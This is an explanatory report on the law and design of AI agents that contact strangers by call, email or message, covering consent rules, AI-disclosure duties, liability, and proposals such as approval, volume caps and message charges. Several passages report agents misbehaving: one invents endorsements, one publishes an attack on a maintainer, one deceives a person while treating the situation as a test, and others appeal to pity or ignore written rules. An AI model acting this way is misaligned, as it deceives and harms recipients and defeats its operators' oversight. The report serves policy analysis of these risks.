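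US children's privacy law solves the same problem by letting a service collect a parent's contact details solely to ask for consent, and requiring the service to delete them if it does not get consent within a reasonable time. The agent could likewise send Anna one email and delete her details if she doesn't reply. It would still need a record that it had asked, or it might find her on the clinic's website next month and email her again.

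## Which laws limit the contact itself?

The Irish company can probably send Anna its first email lawfully, because the email asks her a question and doesn't try to sell her anything. Legislators wrote most of the rules on unwanted contact to restrain salespeople and scammers, long before software could ask people sensible questions. The legal limits on an AI system contacting someone therefore depend mainly on which channel it uses and whether it is selling something. Newer laws address whether it must identify itself as an AI.

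### Calls

The US has one of the strictest rules on AI callers. Its Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires the recipient's prior express consent for any non-emergency call to a mobile phone that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice, even if the caller isn't selling anything. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act. According to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*, the FCC's reason was that "a person is not speaking them". Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes that the rule still applies when a live agent uses an AI-generated voice to make it seem that they are speaking.

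The act also covers home landlines, as Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) explains, but with more exceptions.

| Phone | AI-voice call that advertises | AI-voice call that only asks a question |
|---|---|---|
| Any mobile | Written consent | Consent, which can be spoken |
| Home landline | Written consent | No consent for up to three calls in 30 days |
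| Business landline | No consent | No consent |

These rules give businesses little protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes that the act mainly protects them from automated calls to their mobile phones. Google can therefore call a salon's landline to ask about prices, but it needs consent from a dog groomer who works alone and lists a mobile number. Google can ask for that consent when the groomer sets up a business profile, but a stranger's agent doesn't have that opportunity. State laws can be stricter, which may be why Google doesn't offer its price calls in five states.

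Anyone who gets an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The act didn't apply to Rachel's calls to Irish pubs. If the same 2,052 people had answered on American mobiles without consenting, Cortland could have owed them $1,026,000. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025, in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson, that judges in such lawsuits don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the act. They will probably still agree with the FCC that an AI voice is artificial, because it fits the ordinary meaning of the word.

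Polls and surveys aren't telemarketing, so the national Do Not Call list doesn't cover them, but an AI pollster still needs consent to ring a mobile. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to waive this requirement for political organisations. It argued that AI calls could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that campaigns would use AI calls to deceive people just before the November elections. In 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and suggested they skip the state's primary.

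The argument about polling has some merit, because people who agree in advance to automated calls are unlikely to be typical voters. But human pollsters can already call mobile phones without consent if they dial by hand, so the waiver would mainly make polling cheaper. In October an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

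A caller with consent can still leave people thinking they are talking to a human. FCC rules require callers using an artificial voice to identify who is responsible for the call, but not to disclose the technology. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring AI callers to disclose their use of AI at the start of every call (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal apparently hasn't become a rule, and in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed a similar requirement among the bills before Congress.

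People may also find it harder to stop the calls. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for its September meeting, would let callers choose the one method people can use to withdraw consent. Callers could also apply each withdrawal to a single category of non-sales call, because, the FCC reasons, someone who stops payment reminders may still want fraud alerts. But someone who tells an AI interviewer not to call again might have to repeat the request through the company's chosen method, and could still get calls from the same company about another subject.

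California's *Public Utilities Code section 2874* requires a human to speak first when a caller uses an automatic calling device. That person must disclose any artificial voice and ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the message. But *AB 2905*, Perez's analysis for a California Assembly committee, shows that the law defines the device partly by its ability to send a "prerecorded message". An AI system that makes up its sentences during the call may therefore not be covered. Legislators considered adding artificial voices to the definition, but Perez warned that this could affect legitimate calls and recommended the disclosure requirement instead.

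### Email and messages

The main US email law, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, lets companies email strangers without permission. The companies must use truthful sender details and subject lines, identify advertisements as such, give a postal address, offer a way to opt out and honour opt-out requests within ten business days. Nearly all of these requirements apply only to messages whose primary purpose is commercial. Wren's $30 offer to Horgan clearly qualifies. Organ's email to Jay mixed a question with a pitch, so its status depends on whether a reasonable recipient would read it as an advertisement.

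The thank-you note AI Village sent Pike sold nothing, so CAN-SPAM would not have covered it, however many such notes AI Village had sent. Recipients can't sue under the act in any case. Only the FTC, other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can.

US limits on text messages fall between those on calls and those on email. Texts need consent if they come from an autodialer, which the Congressional Research Service describes as equipment that stores or produces numbers with a random or sequential number generator. The Supreme Court read that definition narrowly in Facebook v. Duguid (2021). An agent that finds one person's number on a website and texts it probably isn't an autodialer, so it could text a stranger a question without consent, even though it would need consent to ask the same question in a voice call.

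In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires prior consent for direct marketing to individuals by email or automated call, except when a company emails its own customers about similar products. These rules apply to a question only if it counts as marketing, and countries differ on what counts. Germany takes a broad view, and in 2018 its Federal Court of Justice held that a customer-satisfaction survey was advertising even though the seller had sent it in the same email as an invoice. German law also protects businesses from unsolicited marketing emails, a matter the directive leaves to each country.

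The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), from 2003, require consent for marketing emails to individuals and sole traders but not to companies. The ICO, which enforces them, treats direct messages on social media as email. It does not count genuine market research as marketing, but it does count sales pitches presented as surveys. Automated marketing calls require consent from companies as well as individuals. That rule covers "recorded matter", so, like California's law on calling devices, it may not cover speech that an AI generates during the call. The TCPA avoids this gap because it covers artificial voices as well as recorded ones.

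### Duties to identify the AI

The EU has the broadest identification duty. Article 50(1) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to build them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left this duty in place. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that within Article 50, only the rule on marking AI-generated content was delayed. That delay ended on 2 December 2026.

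The duty protects strangers as well as users. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it applies even if the AI system starts the exchange. An agent that makes bookings or handles correspondence must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. An email can be labelled at the top, and a voice agent should identify itself at the start of the call. A vague word such as "assistant" is not enough, so the phrase "automated service" in Google's script might not be enough in Europe either.

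Wren told Horgan that nobody employed it, so it would fail the guidelines' requirement to name whoever it acts for. That requirement is open to challenge, though, because the guidelines aren't binding and Article 50(1) only requires disclosure that the system is an AI. According to Conventus Law, writing about a draft, the guidelines also go beyond Article 50(1) in saying that an agent should identify itself wherever contact with a person is plausible, even if it isn't certain. This is easier to defend, because a provider that can't predict whom its agent will write to could otherwise ignore the duty.

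The guidelines also describe several exceptions:

- An AI-written message needs no notice if a person properly reviewed it and sent it. Someone who approves 25 emails with one click has probably not reviewed them properly.
- A system built and used solely for scientific research is exempt. An EU university might rely on this to repeat the Zurich experiment, though research ethics and data-protection law would still apply.
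- Police may use an undercover AI if the law authorises it, with safeguards for other people's rights.

A provider that breaks the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for a small company, whichever is lower). Anyone who thinks a provider has broken the duty can complain to the authorities.

California's bot law is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bans using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is also to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. An AI that poses as a student and asks strangers about their illnesses for a research database does not break this law. The law may not cover email, because *Business and Professions Code Section 17940* (2024) defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website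 or application.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required every bot to disclose that it is a bot before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes a test in which a customer-service bot agreed to hide its identity from a dermatology patient and promised that "Jessica won't even know she's talking to an AI agent." The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

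Other laws mostly protect customers or users.

| Law | When it requires AI identification | Does it protect strangers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with a person | Yes |
| California's bot law | A bot would otherwise deceive someone to make a sale or win a vote | Yes, but only from those deceptions |
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | A business's chatbot could pass for a human to a consumer | Only as consumers |
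| Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025 | A consumer clearly asks whether a business is using AI | Only as consumers |
| California's and New York's companion laws | Someone uses an AI companion | No |
| China's proposed rules on human-like AI (December 2025) | Someone uses a service that imitates human personality | No |

The Chinese proposal would also make providers remind users after two hours of continuous use that they are talking to an AI, and get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from the conversation. These protections are useful for someone who regularly confides in an AI companion, but a stranger who gets one message from that companion would need to rely on other rules.

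### The same question in three places

Suppose a volunteer history group uses an agent to ask people what their local outdoor swimming pool charged in 1985. The agent finds personal contact details online and approaches people in San Diego, Leipzig and Brighton. It sells nothing, and none of the people it contacts has dealt with the group before.

| Channel | California | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
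| Email | Lawful without consent. No AI identification. | Lawful without consent. AI identification required. | Lawful without consent. No AI identification. |
| Synthetic voice, to a mobile | Consent required. The call must name the caller. | No consent to ring, but consent to record. AI identification required. | Lawful without consent. No AI identification. |
| Social-media message | Lawful without consent. No AI identification. | Lawful without consent. AI identification required. | Lawful without consent. No AI identification. |

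The table covers only the law on contact. The group would also have data-protection duties in Germany and the UK, and social networks may ban automated messages in their terms of service.

Recording laws also limit these calls. A voice agent usually turns the other person's speech into text, and many systems keep the audio. In Germany it is a crime to record someone's private words without permission, and California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to being recorded. Even if an AI caller starts by saying that it is an AI and is recording, it still has to wait for an answer before it records.

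Suppose a swimwear shop sends the agent to ask the same people what they would pay for a new swimsuit. In Germany the shop would need express consent on all three channels, because the courts would probably treat the question as advertising. In the UK it might not need consent if the survey were genuine research, but it would need consent on all three channels if the agent also mentioned the summer sale. In California the email would still be lawful, though a promotional one would need an opt-out and a postal address. The recipient in Brighton may find the swimsuit question no more annoying than the one about 1985, and may spend just as long reading it.

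### Who answers for an agent's choice?

An AI system isn't a legal person, so a court has to hold a person or company responsible for what the system does. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a passenger. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A court still has to choose between the operator, the platform that runs the agent and the developer of its model.

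The FCC faced a similar choice in 2015 over phone apps that texted invitations to their users' contacts. Glide's app sent them to everyone in the contact list with little involvement from the user, so the FCC treated the company as the sender. TextMe's users chose the recipients and pressed a button, so the FCC treated the users as the senders. On this reasoning, iLands looks more like Glide, because the people who create agents there needn't choose any recipients, while the company supplies the email addresses and the incentive to use them.

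The ruling concerned texts, but the wording of CAN-SPAM supports a similar argument for email. The act exempts a company that merely carries a message for which "another person has identified the recipients". If an agent found the address by itself, arguably no person identified the recipient, and a platform that runs such agents might lose the exemption. Courts don't seem to have considered this yet.

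The AI Act mostly puts the identification duty on whoever supplies the finished system under their own name. OpenAI has to build its dots to identify themselves in the EU, even if the user is exempt because the errand is purely personal. A company that only carries other people's messages has no such duty. But iLands offers the agents, so it probably counts as a provider if it can foresee that they will write to people in the EU. Article 50 covers systems, not the underlying models, so Anthropic wouldn't be responsible under it for an agent that Sage built from Claude.

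Developers can still be sued on other grounds. In Ambriz v. Google, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit over Google's call-centre AI to go ahead in 2025. The plaintiffs claim that the software listened to their calls to other companies without consent. The judge gave weight to the allegation that Google could use those calls to improve its own models. If other courts agree, a developer that keeps the right to train on an agent's calls will face legal risk from them, even if it didn't request the calls.

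Laws that require intent work poorly when an AI agent chooses how to contact people. Suppose an operator tells an agent only to find customers, and the agent decides to pose as a human. California's bot law requires an intent to mislead, which the operator may never have had. The ban on blaming the AI's autonomy doesn't establish that intent. The TCPA handles this better because a recipient can claim the basic $500 in damages without proving that anyone meant to break the law.

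So far, enforcement against AI calls has involved calls that people decided to make. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden call, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried it, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' information more thoroughly. No similar penalty is known for a contact that an AI agent decided to make by itself.

### Is existing law enough?

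The FCC's 2024 ruling is the best evidence that old laws can be applied to AI. It applied a 1991 act to AI voices without waiting for Congress, and recipients could rely on it immediately. Broad new rules might also restrict useful calls, as Perez warned. In the US they could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, which is stronger for non-commercial messages than for advertising. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule requiring a permit to go door to door for a cause. A law requiring consent before emailing someone a question would probably face the same objection.

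The privacy group EPIC argued to the FCC that existing call law is inadequate for conversational AI systems. It accepted that many AI-voice calls only give information, such as the time of a medical appointment, but wanted interactive calls to require separate explicit consent and a disclosure during the call. The distinction makes sense for information requests because an interactive system, unlike a recording, can ask follow-up questions. Someone who agreed years ago to automated reminders from a clinic has not clearly agreed to be interviewed.

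Collecting penalties is another weakness. The Congressional Research Service reports that neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any of the robocall penalties imposed in 2023. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine cases to the department, which actively pursued two. A large share of illegal robocalls also start overseas. New duties would run into the same problems, so this record supports enforcing existing law more than adding to it.

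US law hardly regulates non-commercial email, so better enforcement would not limit it. An agent can send a stranger a question without consent, an AI label or a way to opt out, and 40 other agents can do the same. Extending the EU's identification duty to the US would place little burden on operators and would not stop their agents from asking anything. It would help people like the bar staff who took Rachel for a human, but it would not have helped Rob Pike, whose email named its sender as Claude Opus 4.5.

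## What limits should apply, and how could they be enforced?

Where the law leaves a gap, as it does for non-commercial email in the US, limits on AI-initiated contact will have to come mostly from the people who build agents, run them and carry their messages. These people disagree about who should decide whether to contact a stranger.

### Who should make the decision?

Simon Willison thinks only a person should decide whether an AI agent's email is sent. AI Village's staff had written about the false claims in their agents' emails to charities. Willison replied that the main problem was the lack of human review before the agents emailed real people, even if the emails had been accurate. AI Weirdness, a blog whose author once got six emails from an AI agent within a minute, goes further and suggests that companies perhaps shouldn't offer such tools at all.

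Willison's reason is that taking up a stranger's time calls for human judgement. But people have always sent junk mail, and a person could easily tell an agent to email 25 strangers about the price of a hall. A human decision probably protects recipients more through its slowness than through its judgement, since nobody can think properly about thousands of emails a day. It also gives recipients someone to hold responsible.

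AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith defended giving agents email accounts. The project studies how well agents do real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event, and they can't do these without dealing with the outside world. That is a good reason to let an agent email a venue, which expects enquiries, but not to let one email Rob Pike, because Sage could have tested thank-you notes on volunteers. The test would have been less realistic, since volunteers would have been more patient than Pike, but that would have been acceptable for AI Village.

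Jonas Kgomo would let agents contact people if each message carried verifiable proof of who had authorised it. The recipient could then check who was behind the message, what the agent was allowed to do and how to reach someone able to stop it. This would have helped Horgan, who couldn't find out who was behind Wren. It would do less to reduce the number of unwanted messages, because a marketing firm could send 10,000 emails with valid proof that it had authorised them. Kgomo accepts that a relevant message may still be uninvited.

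iLands kept its agents' outreach and added an unsubscribe link. In effect, its agents may write to anyone who has not yet objected, which leaves the work of limiting contact to the recipients.

### The case for letting agents ask

Some people badly need an answer and can't easily ask for it themselves. Suppose a child needs a scarce medicine by the evening, and none of the 60 pharmacies within reach shows its stock online. A parent might manage a dozen calls. An agent could call all 60, and could do so for a parent who is deaf or doesn't speak the local language. At a minute per call, this would take an hour of the pharmacists' combined time, or less if the agent stopped once it found the medicine.

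The parent asked for those calls, so Willison might well accept them. A harder case is an agent that compares charities for a donor and notices that one charity's donation page now sends money to an unfamiliar account. The charity would want to know immediately. If the agent may tell only the donor, and the donor is asleep, other people could keep sending money to a thief overnight. A strict ban on contact that the agent itself chooses to make would also stop an AI system from checking a damaging claim with the person it concerns before repeating it.

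These examples support exceptions more than a general permission. But somebody has to decide which messages qualify, and a kind goal is not enough, since the agent that wrote to Pike had one. An exception would work better if it depended on facts that other people can check. For example, an agent could be allowed to write without approval to an address that an organisation publishes for security reports, or to ask a business about something it sells.

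### Search first, then get approval

An agent should look for an answer before it asks a person. The customer-service test described earlier suggests that this rule could prevent many needless questions with very little downside. The rule fails when the written information is wrong, for example because a shop changed its hours last week. It can also make an agent more intrusive. To learn whether Anna, the physiotherapist, works on Saturdays, an agent could read five years of her social media posts, but most people would prefer that it send her one question.

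A person could approve each message individually or a whole category of messages at once. MultiMail, an email service for AI agents, lets operators approve or reject each outgoing message with one click. An attentive operator would have caught the AI Village agents' invented endorsements this way. But *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns that people who must approve many actions quickly can't properly consider each one. One-click approval makes this problem worse. The paper raises the idea of minimum review times to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp".

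Approval by category takes less effort. An operator might allow an agent to ask up to ten halls for their price on 12 June, and nothing else. This suits routine questions to businesses, but a loosely worded permission can allow contacts the operator didn't intend. For example, permission to ask "anyone who may know the price" includes every past customer whose address the agent can find. The operator should specify the question, the kind of recipient and the maximum number of recipients. Neither form of approval protects recipients much if the operator doesn't care about their time.

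### What the message should contain

A first message should name the AI, the operator and the purpose. This adds only one or two lines, and in the Instagram experiment, replies did not drop detectably when the sender identified itself as an AI agent. The operator's name matters most when something goes wrong. After an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code, six days passed before someone claiming to be its operator came forward, according to AI Weirdness. That person denied having told the agent to write such posts. If the agent had named its operator, Shambaugh could have complained to them on the first day. The obvious weakness of this rule is that an agent can give a false name.

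Agents should not use pressure or appeals to pity. Yun, the iLands agent with a child's face, told Tangermann that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its "first $20 from outside the platform". A recipient can't check what, if anything, such an agent experiences, and may still feel cruel refusing it. Operators would receive fewer replies under this limit, because persuasion works, as the flattery in the earlier Instagram experiment showed.

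The limit would also be hard to apply. "I need the price by Friday" is pressure if the agent made up the deadline, but useful information if the booking really closes then. Some researchers take seriously the possibility that AI systems have interests, and wouldn't want a rule that stopped a system from ever mentioning its own interests. A narrower rule would let an agent describe its situation when somebody asks, but not offer it as a reason to reply or pay.

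Agents should also not ask about sensitive topics, such as illness, debt or religious belief, unless the person has agreed beforehand to discuss them. This would hinder some medical research, since a patients' group looking for people with a rare disease couldn't have an agent ask them directly. It could instead post a public invitation and wait for them to come forward. The rule wouldn't cover questions that seem harmless one at a time, such as those about a first pet and a childhood street. It also can't stop Anna from mentioning a patient when she answers a question about technique, so the operator needs a rule for deleting answers too.

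### Caps and refusals

Most volume limits count each sender's activity separately. They can fail badly because a hundred accounts that each stay just within the limit can still swamp the same person. Some AI agents are already designed to work within such limits. *How the agent manages deliverability and platform limits* describes how CallSine's AI agent for sales outreach adjusts its volume to LinkedIn's limits for each type of account and "rotates message types to avoid triggering platform restrictions".

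A platform could cap the number of unsolicited emails each person receives from all its agents combined. If iLands had allowed one per person per week, Jeff Sebo would have received one instead of about 40. The drawback is that a trivial email might use up the week's allowance and delay an important one. A platform could reduce this problem by collecting the week's requests in a single message and letting the recipient choose among them. One platform's cap also wouldn't limit emails from other platforms, so ten companies that each allow one email a week could still send Sebo ten. The companies could share a list of the people they had contacted, but someone would have to protect it because working email addresses are valuable to spammers.

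When a person refuses, the operator should permanently stop contacting them on every channel. By contrast, the AI sales agent from Lofty, which makes software for estate agents, stops emailing a potential customer who unsubscribes but can still reach them by text and chat. Most people who unsubscribe probably don't want texts either, but only a separate "Do Not Contact" status stops all three.

A permanent refusal has a small drawback, since people change their minds, but they can always get in touch themselves. The drawback is larger when an employee refuses for an entire company, because the owner might have wanted the calls. The sender also has to record the refusal, and an operator who sets up a new agent has to give it that record. Christopher, the iLands agent that wrote to Kgomo, ended its pitch with "no is a complete answer". Kgomo welcomed the line but pointed out that only the sender's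 later behaviour could show whether it was true.

### Short memories and open logs

Deleting answers soon after use protects people from leaks and from later uses they never agreed to. An agent that has hired a hall no longer needs the emails from people who once rented it. Deletion causes more problems for research, where somebody may need to check the original answers years later. People also have to trust the operator to delete the answers, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept a copy.

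Open logs would help with that, but they can also expose what recipients say. Willison could work out what had happened to Pike only because AI Village publishes its agents' transcripts, and any reply from Pike would have become public too. One way to get most of the benefit is to record when each contact happened, who authorised it and for what purpose, but delete what the person said. An inspector could see the full list, and each recipient could see their own entry.

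Shavit and colleagues recommend giving an agent's user a "ledger" of its actions, which takes less effort than approving each one beforehand. They add that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. Emails don't meet that standard, because an interruption like the one to Pike's Christmas morning can't be undone. Logs are therefore more useful for spotting a pattern of bad messages than for preventing the first one.

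### What developers tell their models

Developers can train models to follow some of these limits. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and these documents address messages to strangers mainly through general principles.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One of its five core values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value should count in favour of leaving a stranger alone, but there are still few settled norms for AI-initiated contact.

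OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent with vague instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. Those details could easily include whom to email. Users can override the Model Spec's "user-level" rules but not its "root-level" ones, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. An unwanted email is one such side effect, so the user who benefits from it can now set aside a principle that helped protect its recipient. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an assessment by one of Anthropic's Opus models that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

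Other parts of the revision protect strangers better. A model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or acting indirectly. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to do it instead. A model must also treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise. A rule like that would have applied to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which convinced itself that the maintainer it was deceiving was part of a test.

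The Model Spec also covers what an agent may reveal when it writes to other people. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, having mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy to protect the user's privacy.

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators and users, but should also give weight to other people's interests. These principles clearly rule out inventing an endorsement from Heifer International. It is less clear whether they rule out a polite, truthful email to someone who has already received 39 that week, especially as Claude would have no way of knowing about the others.

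These documents describe what the companies aim for. OpenAI concedes that its working models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). The simulated hacking scenarios showed that models can differ enormously in how they treat outsiders. Nobody has published a comparable test of how readily models send strangers unnecessary questions, though one would be much easier to run. A developer's rules also do little to constrain a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

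### Telling an agent to stop, or making it stop

An operator can instruct an agent not to email strangers, or can remove its ability to do so. When Sage told its agents to stop emailing strangers, Binksmith reported that they were "switching their approach completely". But Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when its notes contained a rule against it, so a written rule may fail when an agent has already settled on a plan.

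Taking away the tool is more reliable, but only if the agent can't open an email account elsewhere, as AI Village's agents could have done. Shavit and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's network access to monitored channels.

An agent that needs email for its job can't work without the tool. AI Weirdness argues that if an operator lets an agent delete files, adding "but only do that when it makes sense" won't make this safe. For email, a safer design would have the agent draft messages and an ordinary program send them. The program would hold the account password, and before sending anything it would check the address against a list of refusals and the day's message count against a limit. An argument that misleads the language model wouldn't change that limit. MailChannels' *When Your AI Agent Goes Rogue, Who Pays*, based on a podcast with the identity engineer Dick Hardt, similarly argues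 that an agent needs "a separate brain that says no".

Counting emails doesn't reveal whether they are cruel or false. A second AI system could check for that, but Shavit and colleagues list several drawbacks. Using the same model as a checker could double the computing bill, which gives companies that compete on price a reason to check less. A smaller checker costs less but may miss more. A malicious reply that takes control of the agent could also take control of a checker that reads it.

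Operators also need a plan for stopping an agent in the middle of a task. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that shuts down after inviting two of the five people to a meeting. They suggest that it prepare a message in advance telling those two that the meeting may not happen. An agent that questions people needs a similar plan, because if an operator stops a survey after 50 of 100 emails, somebody still has to read the replies and record the refusals.

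### Platforms and mail providers

A platform such as iLands can enforce limits that no single operator can, because it can monitor the email from all its agents. A simple limit on how fast agents send email would have stopped the six emails in one minute. The platform could also pause an agent automatically after several complaints. Shavit and colleagues propose a similar measure for more serious dangers, modeled on the way stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. In mid-September 2026, iLands was still reviewing its volume limits. Three more emails from its agents arrived during the few hours Koebler spent writing about the company.

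Mail providers have even more power, since they decide what reaches an inbox. Koebler credits Google and other providers with largely solving the original spam problem. They track how often people mark a sender's messages as junk. According to *One-Click Unsubscribe vs Plain-Text Opt-Out*, a guide for people who send sales emails, providers want complaints below about 0.1% of messages and treat about 0.3% as a hard limit. Three complaints about the 775 emails that iLands agents sent in the earlier example would exceed that limit.

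This gives a company that sends from one domain a strong reason to control its agents. It works poorly against an agent that sends a few well-written emails from an ordinary account, because a provider can't learn much from one complaint about 25 messages. Spammers have long exploited this by splitting their mail into many small streams. One-click unsubscribing has a similar limit. Alibaba Cloud's *Unsubscribe feature guide* notes that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo widely support it, but each click removes the recipient from only one sender's list.

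Mail providers are in the best position to apply a cap per recipient, because they see everything that arrives in an inbox, whichever platform sent it. Sebo's provider could let him accept three AI-initiated emails a week and hold the rest in a separate folder. But it would need to know which emails came from agents, which would require honest labels or a very good detector. Phone companies have a harder job because they have to judge a call before anyone speaks, using only the number and its history.

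### Proving who is behind a message

Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, like a business registration, that records who is responsible for the agent. They would keep this optional in many situations, to avoid exposing everything people do with AI. But anyone dealing with an agent over money or private data could demand the identifier first. Shavit and colleagues expect criminals to forge identifiers, because they would have a lot to gain.

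Emails already carry some proof of which domain sent them, so a recipient can verify that an email came from iLands, but not which operator was behind it or for what purpose. Hardt, who helped write OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on someone's behalf in another, is now building AAuth for software that makes its own decisions. AAuth is meant to help show who authorised an agent's action. Kgomo's proposal needs something like this. In the hall example, a signed permission might state that the agent may ask venues about prices until 30 June. A mail program could check the signature and date automatically, but only a reader could tell whether the question was really about prices.

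*Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026) proposes a more limited kind of proof. An agent's email would carry evidence that the sending system has access to a genuine security component, such as a chip from a known manufacturer. This could make it expensive to create thousands of fake senders, since each would need its own hardware. But the draft also allows software-managed keys, which are presumably easy to create in large numbers. Drake says the evidence doesn't show where the message was composed. It also gives no reason to think the message is honest or welcome.

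The most serious objection to identifiers is that they remove anonymity. A worker might use an agent to ask former colleagues about an employer's safety failures, and someone in a country hostile to abortion might use one to ask clinics about the procedure. Naming the operator in either message could be dangerous. A registry could work like car number plates, with the recipient seeing only a number and the registry revealing the name after a serious complaint. That would protect the worker from the employer, but it would not protect anyone from a government that could order the registry to hand over its records, so there should still be a way to ask some questions without registering.

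Registration could also burden small operators, so a registry could exempt those who contact only a few strangers. The threshold would have to apply to a platform's total as well. Otherwise, 775 agents on one platform that send one email each would all be exempt.

### Charging for each message

Identifiers only show who is asking, whereas charging for each message would make operators ask fewer people. In the earlier example, the agent sent 25 emails to learn the price of Hall B because each one cost it only a cent. If it also had to pay a $1 charge per email, the fifth email would cost $1.01 and be worth only $0.98, so the agent would stop after four.

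| Charge per email | Emails sent at once | Chance of getting the price | Net gain to the operator | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 99.6% | $11.70 | −$13.30 |
| $0.10 | 14 | 96% | $9.93 | −$2.67 |
| $1 | 4 | 59% | $3.04 | $3.04 |
| $3 | 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

As before, each email takes $1 worth of the recipient's time. The charge doesn't reduce the last column, because whoever receives the money gains what the operator loses. At $1, the operator pays for exactly the time it takes from others, so its best choice is also best for everyone. At $3, the operator sends no emails, although a few would have been worth sending.

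The charge also gives operators a stronger reason to email people one at a time. Without it, doing so earns an operator only 25 cents more than sending 25 emails at once. With a $1 charge, emailing one person at a time earns the operator $6.95 on average, compared with $3.04 for sending four emails together.

Requiring human approval also limits how many emails an operator sends. If reviewing an email takes $1 worth of the operator's time, the operator will also stop after four. But a recipient can spend a $1 payment, whereas nobody gets back the time spent on review. Four emails with four reviews would leave everyone together 96 cents worse off, unless catching mistakes saved more than that. A charge is therefore better for simple questions to businesses, while review is worth the extra time for an email that could frighten or defame someone.

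No single price would suit everyone. A dollar is too little for Sebo in a week with 40 emails and too much for a pub that would advertise its Guinness for free. Recipients could set their own price, or refund the charge when they were glad to hear from the sender. LinkedIn has long used a similar system, which gives paying members a limited number of credits for messaging strangers and returns a credit when the recipient replies. But refunding every reply rewards senders for any message that gets an answer, which is also the flaw in the Instagram agent's reward, so recipients should be able to reply "no, thank you" and keep the dollar.

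A charge would also weigh most heavily on people with little money. The volunteer history group that asked about swimming pools would owe $1,000 for writing to 1,000 people, a bill that a swimwear company could easily afford. Refunds would help the group if people enjoyed its question. No mail provider could easily introduce a charge alone, since senders would object and its users would miss email they wanted. A platform such as iLands could start sooner because it already deducts tokens from its agents' budgets for every action. It could deduct far more for an email to a stranger than for a search. It would have to monitor the effect on the agents' tone, because an agent that runs out of tokens sooner has more reason to beg.

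### Senders who ignore every rule

A fraudster won't honour a refusal or register an agent. Even a charge that nobody could avoid might not deter them. In the earlier fraud example, a tailored message was worth $2 and cost ten cents to produce, so a $1 charge would still leave a profit of 90 cents. The fraudster would be more selective, because a message would be worth sending only to people with at least a one in 910 chance of paying, instead of one in 10,000. In practice, many fraudsters would avoid the charge by sending from stolen accounts, whose owners would get the bill.

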